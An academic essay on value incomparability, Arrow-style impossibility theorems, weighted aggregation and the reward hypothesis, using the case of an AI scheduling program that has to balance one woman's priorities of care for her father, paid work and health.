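Wlodek Rabinowicz explains value through the preferences it is fitting to have. One option is better than another if rationality requires you to prefer it. Two options are on a par if you may rationally prefer either. The rows of the weights table could then describe three orders that Ines is permitted to hold. All three rank A+ above A, so A+ is better than A, but they place B differently, which is the pattern the small-improvement test detects.

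The account also explains why two people in Ines's position might choose differently without either making a mistake. It uses only three ordinary attitudes (preferring one option, preferring the other and being indifferent), so it can allow a fourth relation between values without a mysterious fourth attitude. Rabinowicz counts 15 logically possible relations, based on whether each of these attitudes, or having none of them, is permitted or required, though he grants that some may never occur.

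Dorr and colleagues object that the account breaks a basic rule of comparison. Normally, if A is at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A, then A is better. But suppose Ines is required either to prefer A to B or to be indifferent between them, and is free to do either. On Rabinowicz's definitions, A is then at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A, but A is not better because she isn't required to prefer it. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this.

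He and Alan Hájek have since suggested a more modest reading, in which the theory replaces the ordinary meaning of "better" with a precise and useful substitute. That seems enough for designing a decision rule, because Ines's program needs a standard for what it may return, and that standard doesn't have to match every use of "better". A later step builds a set of acceptable choices from the permissible rankings.

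### The case that no options are unranked

Dorr and colleagues argue that if two things can be compared at all in some respect, then in that respect one ranks above the other or they are equal. Part of their evidence is that if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we ordinarily conclude that Kyle's is better. This inference seems valid, but it would be a mistake if the papers could be unranked. It seems just as valid with "beautiful" or an invented adjective in place of "good".

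Their more striking argument starts from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose A+ is a good week, A just misses being one, and B is unranked against both. If B is a good week, it is better than A, and if it isn't, A+ is better than B. Either way, B is ranked against one of them, which contradicts the supposition. So no option can be unranked against both a good option and one that is not good.

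A defender of unranked options could accept this and say that comparisons are unusually clear at that line. But it is hard to see why weighing care against work should become easier at the point where a week stops being good. There are also lines between good and very good, and between very good and extremely good, and the same reasoning applies at each. With enough lines, the pattern in the small-improvement argument cannot occur.

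*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable options. Someone who thinks that Ines may rank A and B either way can also reply that the line between good and bad weeks depends on how much care counts. At each permissible weight the good weeks are better than the others, but no order of A and B holds at every weight. On this view, the principle seems compelling because it holds within each ranking that Ines may adopt.

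Dorr and colleagues claim that a ranking exists, but not that we can find it. They suggest that when people say neither option is better, they mean that neither is *definitely* better. Their conclusion allows the ranking to be vague or hidden. They also admit that relations that leave some pairs of options unranked may be theoretically important, even if the English word "better" doesn't express one.

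### What the rule should return

Suppose Ines finds neither A nor B better, and the pair fails the small-improvement test. These philosophers disagree about how to explain such pairs, and their explanations have the following consequences for an aligned rule.

| Explanation | How A and B are related | Aligned output |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability, with Raz's view of choice | No positive relation holds | Either schedule |
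| Incomparability, with Chang's view of choice | No positive relation holds | No right answer |
| Parity (Chang) | Comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Either schedule |
| Vagueness (Broome) | Better, worse or equal, but indeterminate which | Indeterminate |
| Ignorance (Forrester) | Better, worse or equal, but nobody knows which | One right answer that nobody knows, unless the two tie |
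| Several permissible rankings (Rabinowicz) | Ines may prefer either | Either schedule |
| Comparability (Dorr and colleagues) | Better, worse or equal | Almost always one right answer, though it may be vague or hidden |

Raz, Chang and Rabinowicz disagree about why A and B are not ranked, but their views all allow a program to return either one in a single choice from this menu. A designer who only wants to know which schedules are permitted doesn't have to decide which view is right. Chang also thinks that a person can commit herself to one of two options on a par and so give herself a reason for it, and her proposal for the design of AI systems builds on this idea.

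Vagueness makes little difference to what the program does, because the program has to draw a line somewhere and no line is definitely wrong. It matters more to anyone who checks the program's work. If A and B are on a par, an auditor can truthfully say that returning A was aligned with Ines's values. If it is indeterminate which is better, it may also be indeterminate whether returning A was aligned.

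Suppose there is a true weight on the care of Ines's father, but the program doesn't know it and treats every value between 1 and 2 as equally likely. B is then better than A with a probability of two thirds, and its total is half a point higher on average, so the program should return B as the better bet. If the walk is added, A+ is better than B with a probability of two thirds and leads by half a point on average, so the program should switch. On Rabinowicz's view, there may be no true weight for these probabilities to describe, and B remains permissible after the improvement. Whether adding a single walk should change Ines's schedule therefore depends on which explanation the designer accepts.

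A program that treats unranked options as exact ties makes a similar mistake. It might toss a coin between A and B, but it would always choose A+ over B. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot avoid this confusion, because they are built to optimise. Under a single score, any option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Discarding dominated options doesn't help, because two undominated options may be equal or unranked.

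If Chang is right about rational choice and the two schedules are incomparable, neither is a correct output, and the rule can only hand the choice back to the person. Raz would let the rule return either schedule. The disagreement about rational choice therefore matters more here than the agreement that the options are incomparable.

On Rabinowicz's account, a list of permitted schedules does not settle whether a program must return the one Ines actually prefers. Suppose she is allowed to prefer either schedule and prefers B. A program that returns A has done nothing her values rule out, but it has overridden a preference she was entitled to have. That output is aligned if the standard is to return an acceptable option, but not if the standard is to return the choice she would have reached herself.

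## Arrow's theorem applied to one person's priorities

Ines may be unable to rank A against B when they are her only options. Adding C creates a further problem, even for a program that never weighs her father's care against her work. Suppose the program uses only the order of the schedules within each column, and treats one schedule as better overall than another if it is better on most of her priorities.

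| Comparison | Better for care | Better for work | Better for health | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | C | B |
| C and A | A | C | C | C |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no schedule is best. Whichever of the three schedules the program returns, another is better on two of her three priorities. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet discovered the same pattern among voters.

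The program could get a result by comparing two schedules at a time and keeping the winner, but the result would depend on which two it compares first. If it starts with B and C, B wins. A then beats B, and D beats A because D is better for work and health. The program returns D, although C dominates D.

### Circular choices in an experiment

Some people have circular preferences. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students (27%) preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

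May's explanation was that the students who gave circular answers preferred whichever partner was better on more criteria. X is cleverer and richer than Y, Y is cleverer and better-looking than Z, and Z is better-looking and richer than X. The results fit this explanation well, since no student preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. But the other 45 students gave consistent rankings, so people don't always choose by counting criteria. Circular answers also don't prove that someone has circular preferences, because a person whose ranking changes between questions can give them too. And even a student who did choose by counting might reject the method after noticing that it produced a circle.

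### Priorities in the place of voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 which methods could turn the rankings of several people into one ranking for society. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, explain how to ask his question about anything with several dimensions, by treating each dimension as a voter with a matching ranking. For Ines, the voters are her three priorities. Arrow's conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents them, then become:

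- **Unrestricted domain.** The method works however the priorities rank the options.
- **Ordering.** The overall ranking makes any two options better, worse or equal, and it is transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Weak Pareto.** An option that is better on every priority is better overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall comparison of two options depends only on how each priority orders those two.
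- **Non-dictatorship.** No priority always prevails. A priority is a "dictator" if any option it ranks above another is also above it overall.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority rule fails the ordering condition, as Ines's schedules show. Adding up scores violates the independence condition, and so does Borda counting, which gives an option points for its place in each column. Putting her father's care strictly first and using the other priorities only to break ties meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

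"Dictator" is a loaded word for a priority, because a political dictator overrides other people, while Ines wrongs nobody by letting one of her own priorities prevail. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List separates the dictatorship of a person from the "dominance" of a dimension, and thinks a strict hierarchy of dimensions can be defensible if the people deciding agree on it. But if Ines put care first in such a hierarchy, a schedule scoring 9.1 for care and 0 for both work and health would beat A, which scores 9, 2 and 5, and few people who stand behind all three priorities would accept that.

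May had already concluded from Arrow's theorem that we should expect circular preferences when a person's criteria conflict. Kelsey (1986) took up the idea when analysing conflicts between one person's objectives. That year, Steedman and Krause applied the theorem to an individual decision-maker modelled on Goethe's Faust, who complains of two souls in his breast. Leibo and colleagues also apply it within a single individual in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

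### Priorities that leave some options unranked

Arrow assumed that every voter can rank every pair of options, but a priority may not be able to. Ines might have no view on whether her father is better off with two visits from her or ten hours of a nurse's time. Binder's *Plural identities and preference formation* therefore lets each priority leave some pairs unranked, and asks when a transitive overall ranking is still possible.

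Her first theorem is for three or more options and makes these demands on the method:

1. It must produce a transitive overall ranking from any combination of priorities, though the ranking may have gaps.
2. For each pair of options, some priority must be able to settle the comparison when it is the only one that ranks them.
3. If an option is better overall, it must stay better as long as it keeps its support and no further priority turns against it.

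Only a method that gives one priority complete control can meet these conditions. If that priority leaves two options unranked, the method leaves them unranked too, even if all the other priorities agree on how to rank them.

This rules out the tie-breakers that made a strict order of priorities look workable. Suppose her father's care ranks week G above week E but doesn't rank week F against either, while work ranks E above F and F above G. If care comes first and work decides the pairs that care doesn't rank, then E is above F, F is above G, and G is above E.

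In Binder's next theorem, power is spread more widely, because any priority settles a pair of options that it alone ranks. With four or more options, this can produce a cycle from only two priorities. Suppose Ines visits her father in weeks 1 and 2, more often in week 1, while a nurse looks after him in weeks 3 and 4, for longer in week 3. She can't rank visits against nursing, so care ranks only week 1 above week 2 and week 3 above week 4. At work, she spends weeks 2 and 3 on one project and weeks 4 and 1 on another. She gets more done in week 2 than in week 3, and more in week 4 than in week 1, but she can't compare the projects, so work ranks only week 2 above week 3 and week 4 above week 1. Just one priority ranks each of these four pairs, so week 1 is above week 2, week 2 above week 3, week 3 above week 4, and week 4 above week 1.

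In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz describe a similar cycle with three options and three dimensions, and reject the principle that generates it. They argue that when two options are unranked on one dimension, this may be a reason to leave them unranked overall. That seems right for Ines. If she can't compare visits with nursing, getting more done at work in week 2 isn't enough to make that week better than week 3.

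The principle is more plausible when a priority leaves two options unranked because they don't differ in anything it concerns. But this is indifference rather than incomparability. *Arrovian juntas* points out that, unlike incomparability, indifference is always transitive. If care were indifferent between weeks 2 and 3, and between weeks 4 and 1, it could not also rank week 1 above week 2 and week 3 above week 4, so this cycle could not arise.

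Binder restores consistency by excluding some combinations of priorities. Her condition, "Value Consistency", requires that if one priority puts X above Y and another puts Y above Z, some priority puts X above Z. A related condition, "Value Overlap", serves a similar purpose for majority rule. The four weeks violate Value Consistency because neither priority puts week 1 above week 3. Where the condition holds, an option can count as better overall if at least one priority favours it and none opposes it. This method is transitive and has no dictator, but only because it never settles a conflict between priorities. For Ines's original four schedules, it is the same as dominance.

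### Hurley's objection

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a person weighing their own values. Arrow's proof compares different *profiles* of the same options, where a profile is a set of rankings, one for each voter or priority. This makes sense for voters, because they can change their minds about a candidate who stays the same. Hurley argued that the ranking a value gives can't change while the options stay the same.

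A is better than B for Ines's father because it gives him more of her time. If B gave him more, it would be a different schedule. Philosophers say that value *supervenes* on an option's other features, meaning that two options can't differ in value without differing in some other way. So no possible profile keeps A and B exactly as they are but makes B better for her father. Hurley concludes that we have no reason to demand a method that could handle such a profile, so the condition of unrestricted domain is inappropriate.

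Binder defends that condition partly because the method should work for people with different priorities. That is a good reason for a company that sells one program to many customers, but Ines only needs a method that works for her.

Hurley's objection blocks Arrow's proof, but majority rule still produces the cycle among A, B and C, because that cycle uses only the rankings Ines actually has. The objection leaves open the possibility that another method could order those schedules consistently.

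### Theorems about a single profile

The economist Paul Samuelson had raised a similar objection before Hurley. He held that a theory of social welfare needs to rank options for only one profile, people's actual preferences, so Arrow's comparisons between profiles were irrelevant. In 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, answered with versions of the theorem that use a single profile.

They assume *neutrality* instead of independence. This means that if every priority orders one pair of options just as it orders another pair, the overall ranking must order the two pairs the same way. The argument is short, and we can give it for Ines if we assume that her possible weeks include every combination of scores.

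1. Suppose no priority ever prevails against the other two. B is then not above A, because only work favours B. Since the overall ranking has no gaps, A is at least as good as B. By the same reasoning, B is at least as good as C, and C is at least as good as A. So all three are equal.
2. Now raise each of A's scores by 0.1. The new schedule is better than A on every priority, so it is better than A overall, and therefore better than B. But each priority still orders it against B as it ordered A, so by neutrality it is equal to B. This is a contradiction, so some priority must prevail against the other two. By neutrality, it does so for every pair.
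3. Suppose that priority is her father's care. It must also prevail against a single opponent. Take B and C, where only health favours C. A schedule scoring 5 for care, 5 for work and 2 for health is worse than B on every priority, but it is above C, because care favours it and care prevails even when both of the others favour C. So B is above C. The same reasoning works for other pairs, which makes care a dictator.

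Neutrality is much harder to accept than it looks. C and D are each better than A for Ines's work and health, and worse for her father. Neutrality therefore requires that if C ranks above A, D must too. But equal weights rank C first, A second and D third. Ines could find that order reasonable without accepting equal weights, because D is worse than C on every priority and could easily fail to make up for what her father would lose.

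Neutrality also ignores how much of something she already has. Suppose her father's care stands at 9 and her work at 2, and a schedule moves one point from care to work. Another schedule makes the same exchange when care stands at 1 and work at 9. Neutrality requires the same judgment about both exchanges, although the second leaves her father with no care. Samuelson ridiculed neutrality with a similar example about redistributing chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neutrality treats taking from the rich to give to the poor just like taking from the poor to give to the rich, because the pattern of preferences is the same.

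Hurley also applied her objection to these theorems, where it seems even stronger. If an option's value depends on what it is like, a method restricted to how the options rank leaves out most of what makes one better than another.

### A rule that meets many menus

Her objection to unrestricted domain assumes a fixed set of options, but Ines's program must choose from a new set of schedules every week. The first schedule on the list may be the best one for her father this week and the worst one next week. If Arrow's *x*, *y* and *z* stand for places on the list, with different schedules filling them each week, the program could encounter every kind of profile even if Ines's values stay the same.

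The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this reading, in which the letters are only labels, but advises against it because some later work in social choice would not make sense under it. The reading does answer Hurley's complaint about the domain, and it is quite natural for a decision rule, since alignment with Ines depends on what the rule does on every menu it is given.

Treating the letters as labels also changes what independence means. On the usual reading, independence concerns the same two schedules in different profiles, and it allows facts about those schedules to affect their order. If the letters are labels, two different pairs of schedules can fill the same two places in different weeks, and independence requires the program to order both pairs alike whenever her priorities do. This is neutrality applied across menus, and the examples of C, D and A are objections to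 it just as they were within one menu.

Hurley's reply fails for a program that receives only rankings. If Ines ranks each week's schedules once for care, once for work and once for health, and the program receives only those three rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to it in full. A program that also has information about what each schedule contains can treat two pairs of schedules differently, even if her priorities rank both pairs the same way.

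Even the scores may leave out how much each value matters in a given context. Michael Morreau has considered whether simplicity might matter more for theories in physics than in ecology. Similarly, Ines's work might matter more in the week before a deadline, so two menus with identical scores could call for different choices. Hedden and Muñoz would first look for a deeper dimension that explains the difference, such as the risk of letting down a client, but they admit they might not find one.

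### If the overall ranking may have gaps

The first step of the argument from neutrality was to infer "A is at least as good as B" from "B is not above A". That inference is valid only if the overall ranking covers every pair of options. If two of Ines's schedules can be unranked relative to each other, as many of the philosophers who discuss hard choices think, the argument fails at this step and she can avoid a dictator.

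She can't avoid a closely related problem. *Classification aggregation* (2026) describes a result by Allan Gibbard for cases where the individual rankings are complete but the overall ranking may not be. Weymark (1984) also studied this case. If the other conditions still hold, some group of priorities must form an *oligarchy*. An option that ranks higher than another on every priority in the group is better overall. Each priority in the group also has a veto, meaning that an option that ranks lower on that priority can't be better overall than the alternative.

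The table shows what each possible oligarchy would make of Ines's four schedules.

| Priorities with a veto | Overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Care | A, then B, C, D |
| Care and work | B, then C, D; A unranked against all three |
| Care and health | A above B, C above D; other pairs unranked |
| Work and health | C, then D, A; B unranked against all three |
| All three | C above D; other pairs unranked |

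An oligarchy may be a bad way to run a country because it lets a few people block everyone else, but giving each of one person's authoritative priorities a veto is rather appealing. The resulting ranking is the familiar dominance relation, which settles none of her conflicts. If she removes a priority's veto to settle more of them, the remaining priorities can overrule it completely whenever they agree. For example, if health has no veto and the remaining priorities all favor B over C, B ranks above C however large C's advantage in health may be.

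*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) generalises these results to many other kinds of ranking and relation. Under some assumptions only oligarchies are possible, and under slightly stronger ones only dictatorships. Allowing the priorities to be incomplete does not avoid the problem either. Pini and colleagues (2009) proved that, under certain conditions, no method of combining two or more partial rankings of at least three options is fair in a sense close to Arrow's.

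### Which condition to give up

Philosophers of science and engineers have had the same debate about criteria for choosing theories and designs. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, reports that between them they have proposed giving up almost every one of Arrow's conditions. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson thought that engineering criteria rarely conflict in ways that cause cycles. Gaertner answers with four designs, compared by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost, whose rankings contain the same pattern as Ines's. Restricting the domain won't help Ines, because it would exclude the pattern she faces this week.

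She also has little reason to give up weak Pareto, which only requires the program to prefer a schedule that is better for her father, her work and her health. She should give up non-dictatorship if she puts one priority strictly first, and completeness if some of her schedules really are unranked. But giving up only completeness leaves her with an oligarchy. If all her priorities matter to her and she can still settle some conflicts between them, she must give up something else.

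The best condition to reject is the ban on information about intensity, which Arrow built into his framework. Suppose B's score for work falls from 9 to 6.5. B is still the best schedule for work, so the order within each column stays the same, and independence requires the overall comparison of A and B to stay the same too. But with equal weights, B's total falls from 18 to 15.5, just below A's 16. If Ines cares how much better B is for her work, she should reject a condition that prevents the program from using that information.

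She can add scores without letting irrelevant options influence the result. Hedden and Nebel give a version of independence that requires the comparison of two options to depend only on those options' scores. Adding scores satisfies this version, so C has no effect on how A compares with B.

Arrow excluded intensity of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. This reason is less persuasive when all the priorities belong to one person. Ines can ask herself how much her work would have to benefit to make up for an afternoon away from her father, and her answer has authority.

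Scores alone don't avoid the impossibility, however. Amartya Sen showed that measuring strength of preference avoids it only if we can also compare that strength between people, and the same is true of priorities. If the program recorded work on a scale from 0 to 5, halving every work score, A would total 15 and B 13.5, so A would win. Choosing between the two scales requires a judgment about how much a point of work is worth in care or health.

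A program can work with less information if the scores are grades that mean the same in every column, so that a 6 for work is as good as a 6 for health. It can then rank the schedules by their middle grades, which are 5 for A, 6 for B, 6 for C and 5 for D. B and C tie for first, with no cycle and no dictator. But Ines needs common standards for the grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Morreau's proof that an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies when the thresholds for awarding grades may differ widely.

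Some priorities may not support even this much. Jacob Stegenga objects that in science we often know only how each criterion ranks theories and can't compare one criterion with another. Ines's case may be mixed, because paid hours have a natural unit but she may be able to judge her father's care only as better or worse. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that seems to show that no acceptable method can combine such different scales. They think it relies on too narrow a view of measurement, but they don't propose a method of their own.

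The usefulness of information about intensity therefore depends on which comparisons Ines is willing to make. She may be sure that gaining seven points for work is worth losing one point of her father's care. Choosing B over A also gains seven points for work, but it loses three points of care and two of health, and she may have no settled view on whether that is worth it.

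## Weights, strict priority and other formulas

A program that can use all twelve of Ines's scores, and not only the order within each column, still needs a formula to combine them. Several well-known formulas give different results for her week.

| Formula | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (sum of scores) | 16 | 18 | 17 | 14 | B |
| Strict priority, care first (place) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | A |
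| Maximin (worst score) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | C |
| Product of scores | 90 | 162 | 168 | 90 | C |
| Borda count without D | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | Tie |
| Borda count with D | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | C |

*Maximin* chooses the schedule whose lowest score is highest. It chooses C here, because C's lowest score is 4, for care, while B's is 3, for health, and A's is 2, for work. This protects the priority that would fare worst, but it ignores each schedule's other scores. If B scored 10 for both care and work, C would still win, because B would still score 3 for health. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, mentions *softmin*, a smoother function that gives the lowest score the most weight but still counts the others.

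Multiplying the scores also penalises low scores, because losing a point reduces the product by a larger proportion when the score is low. Cutting a score from 2 to 1 halves a schedule's product, just as cutting it from 8 to 4 does, and a single zero makes the product zero.

The Borda count gives a schedule one point for each rival it beats in each column. Without D, the other three schedules tie on three points each. When D is added, C beats it in all three columns, B in two and A in one, so C wins. Ines has no reason to choose D, but including it determines which schedule the program returns.

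Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, study a formula that avoids this defect by allowing mixtures of options, such as lotteries, and by not requiring the overall ranking to be transitive. The formula counts how many voters favour each side of each comparison. With Ines's priorities as the voters, it gives A, B and C a one-in-three chance each, whether or not D is available. That tells her little about her values, because the majority comparisons between the three schedules form a cycle and the lottery treats every schedule in the cycle alike.

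### What a point is worth

Halving the work scores made A beat B under equal weights. Scoring the care of Ines's father from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10 also puts A ahead, 25 to 24, although nothing has changed for either of them.

The statement "all three matter equally" does not determine the weights, because a weight is an exchange rate and is meaningless without units on both sides. A weight with units would be "one point of care on the ten-point scale is worth 1.5 points of work".

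Maximin has a similar problem because it compares a care score directly with a health score. If health is scored from 0 to 20, B's worst score rises to 6 while C's stays at 4, so the maximin choice switches from C to B. The same rescaling moves the equal-weight choice from B to C.

Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because doubling a column doubles every schedule's product and leaves their order unchanged. But the order can change with where each scale starts. If health runs from 1 to 11 instead of from 0 to 10, B's product is 216 and C's is 192, so B wins. None of these changes affects strict priority or the Borda count, because they use only the order within each column, but for the same reason they are subject to Arrow's theorem.

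### Harsanyi's theorem within one person

The best-known argument for a weighted sum comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He was writing about groups, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that alignment researchers use his theorem to justify combining the preferences of many people. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, also applies it to "a single individual's competing interests". For Ines, the theorem has three premises:

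1. Each priority ranks lotteries over schedules as well as the schedules themselves, and does so by expected utility. In other words, we can give each schedule a number such that the priority always favours the lottery with the higher average.
2. Her overall ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility.
3. If every priority is indifferent between two lotteries, she is indifferent between them overall. This premise is called *Pareto indifference*.

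The overall utility of a schedule is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of its utilities for care, work and health, with the same weights on every menu.

By the third premise, two lotteries with the same expected utility for each priority are equally good overall, so overall utility depends only on those three numbers. If we mix two lotteries half and half, the first premise implies that each of the three numbers is the average of its values in the original lotteries, and the second premise implies the same for overall utility. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers have proved the theorem in several ways.

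Ines doesn't have to meet the premises perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a decision-maker's utility stays close to a weighted sum when violations of the Pareto condition are small.

The theorem gives Ines much less information about what the weights are. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, so justifying positive ones takes a stronger premise, that she prefers one schedule to another whenever it ranks higher on all her priorities. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) observes that the theorem does not determine how to choose the weights. Brandl and Brandt add that it concerns a single set of preferences, so the weights may depend on those preferences. If her father's needs changed and the care column ranked her schedules differently, the theorem would not require Ines to keep her old weights.

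The theorem also doesn't justify adding the scores in her table. A score of 5 for care is the right kind of utility only if a certain 5 is exactly as good for her father as a coin toss between 10 and 0. If 0 means that nobody visits him all week, Ines would surely take the certain 5. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. A common worry is that utilities of this kind represent choices between lotteries and need not measure how good anything is.

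Ines might also reject Pareto indifference. Suppose one coin toss gives her either a week that scores 10 on everything or a week that scores 0 on everything. Another gives her either 10 for care and 0 for the rest, or 0 for care and 10 for the rest. Each priority has an even chance of scoring 10 or 0 in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good on each priority, and Pareto indifference requires Ines to be indifferent between them. But she might well prefer the second, because at least one priority is certain to score 10. That preference seems reasonable, and no weighted sum of the three utilities can represent it.

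### An option that no weights pick

Suppose now that Ines considers only care and work, and can choose between weeks that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of them dominates another. If care has weight *w* and work has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weighted sum picks the third week. Maximin picks it because its worst score is 4 and the others' is 0. Multiplying the two scores also picks it, since its product is 16 and the others' is 0.

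*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* states that we can find weights that favour any undominated point. This holds when the parties can mix their options freely. For example, a half-and-half mixture of the first two weeks would score (5, 5) and dominate (4, 4). Ines can't mix her three fixed weeks, so the result doesn't guarantee such weights for her.

Someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises might still call the third week a mistake. Suppose that the scores are utilities in his sense and that Ines ranks (4, 4) above both of the other weeks. Expected utility theory then requires her to rank it above a coin toss between them. But the coin toss has an expected utility of 5 on each priority, so Harsanyi's premises also require her to rank the coin toss above (4, 4), and she can't do both.

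If the scores are ordinary judgments on a ten-point scale, she can choose the third week without being inconsistent. Going from 0 to 4 for care may matter more to her than going from 4 to 10. We can represent this by replacing each score with its square root before adding. The first two weeks then total about 3.2 each, and the third totals 4. The example therefore counts against adding the raw scores, but not against addition in general. A program that multiplies her raw scores by weights and adds them will never choose the third week, whatever the weights.

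### When the priorities can be added at all

Decision analysts have studied which preferences allow this more flexible kind of addition, in which each column may have its own curve. The standard text is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Panchal's lecture slides, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, draw on it and cover several conditions under which the formula takes a simple form.

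For choices without risk, the main condition for an additive formula is *mutual preferential independence*. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* explains that this requires trade-offs among any group of attributes not to depend on the levels of the others. For example, how Ines trades care against work must not depend on her health. In a week when she is ill, she may want one thing to go well, and so prefer scores of 9 for care and 2 for work to 6 for each. When she is well, she may prefer the two 6s. If so, no additive formula fits her preferences, whatever its curves and weights.

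The product of positive scores meets the condition, because multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Maximin doesn't meet it, because its ranking of divisions between care and work can depend on the health score. If health is at 1 and nothing scores lower, it ranks all those divisions equally, but if health is at 10 it doesn't.

Choices under risk need a stronger condition, *additive independence*, which requires Ines to be indifferent between the two coin tosses that tested Pareto indifference above. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced a weaker condition, utility independence, and derived more general formulas that include the additive one as a special case. So Ines could care about how her priorities combine and still have a formula, though a more complicated one.

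If an additive formula fits, she still needs weights. The British government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) recommends *swing weighting*, which attaches a weight to a specific change rather than to a priority in general. Swing weighting starts by rescaling each column so that the worst schedule on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 100.

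| Schedule | Father's care | Paid work | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 17 | 57 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 43 | 75 |

Ines then decides which swing from worst to best matters most to her. Suppose it is the swing in care, from 3 to 9 on the original scale. She gives it a weight of 100 and compares the other swings with it, giving 80 to the swing in work, from 2 to 9, and 50 to the swing in health, from 3 to 7. For each option, she multiplies the rescaled scores by these weights, adds the results and divides by 100. The totals are 125 for A, 130 for B, 112 for C and 72 for D, so she should choose B.

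This solves the problem of units, because her weights refer to changes she can imagine. It also explains why importance alone is a poor basis for a weight. In the guide's example of buying a family car, safety is very important, but it should have little weight if all the cars are about equally safe.

However, the weights are valid only for the menu that produced them. If D disappears, the worst care score becomes 4 and the swing in care shrinks from six points to five. Ines should then reduce the weight on care to about 83, which keeps B on top. If she leaves it at 100, A beats B by 125 to 120, so removing D, a dominated schedule, has changed her choice. This mistake is realistic because people often adjust their weights too little when the range changes.

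The result is also sensitive to Ines's answers. B wins only if she gives the swing in work a weight above 75, and she may not be able to say whether 80 is more accurate than 70. The guide recommends checking how such changes affect the ranking. In its example, moving ten percentage points of weight onto one criterion swaps the top two options. This check shows Ines which judgment matters, but she still has to make that judgment herself.

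### The axioms behind a single reward

Many AI systems learn by maximising a single number, called a *reward*, summed over time. The *reward hypothesis* holds that this is enough to express any goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to be true. They consider preferences over possible histories and lotteries over histories, and a reward that depends only on the latest step. Such a reward can represent the preferences exactly when five axioms hold:

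- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** This is the same requirement as in Arrow's ordering condition, applied to lotteries.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them she prefers.
- **Continuity.** If she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
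- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

Of the axioms, completeness matters most for Ines's hard choice, because a reward, like any single score, cannot leave A and B unranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that if we accept the reward hypothesis, we can encode only goals free of incomparability and incommensurability.

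Independence rules out a natural way of handling several priorities, which is to maximize one while requiring a minimum level of another. Ines might want as much work as possible, provided that her expected health score is at least 5. She then prefers A, which meets this condition, to B, which has a health score of 3. If each is mixed half and half with C, the mixture with A has an expected score of 6 for health and 4 for work, and the mixture with B has 5 for health and 7.5 for work. Both mixtures meet the condition, and the one with B is better for work, so her preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that goals with constraints can violate independence.

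Bowling and colleagues also reply to the objection that real people violate such axioms all the time. They argue that people's behavior can differ from the goals they would express rationally. That is a fair reply if Ines's violations are mistakes, but it is less clear that she has made a mistake if she has thought carefully about A and B and still ranks neither above the other. Bowling and colleagues also mention an alternative theory of utility that does not require completeness.

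*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers several ways of pursuing more than one objective and shows that, apart from trivial cases, no single Markovian reward can express them. Pitis finds that when priorities discount the future at different rates, no aggregate preference can satisfy his axioms if each priority also satisfies them.

### Strict priority

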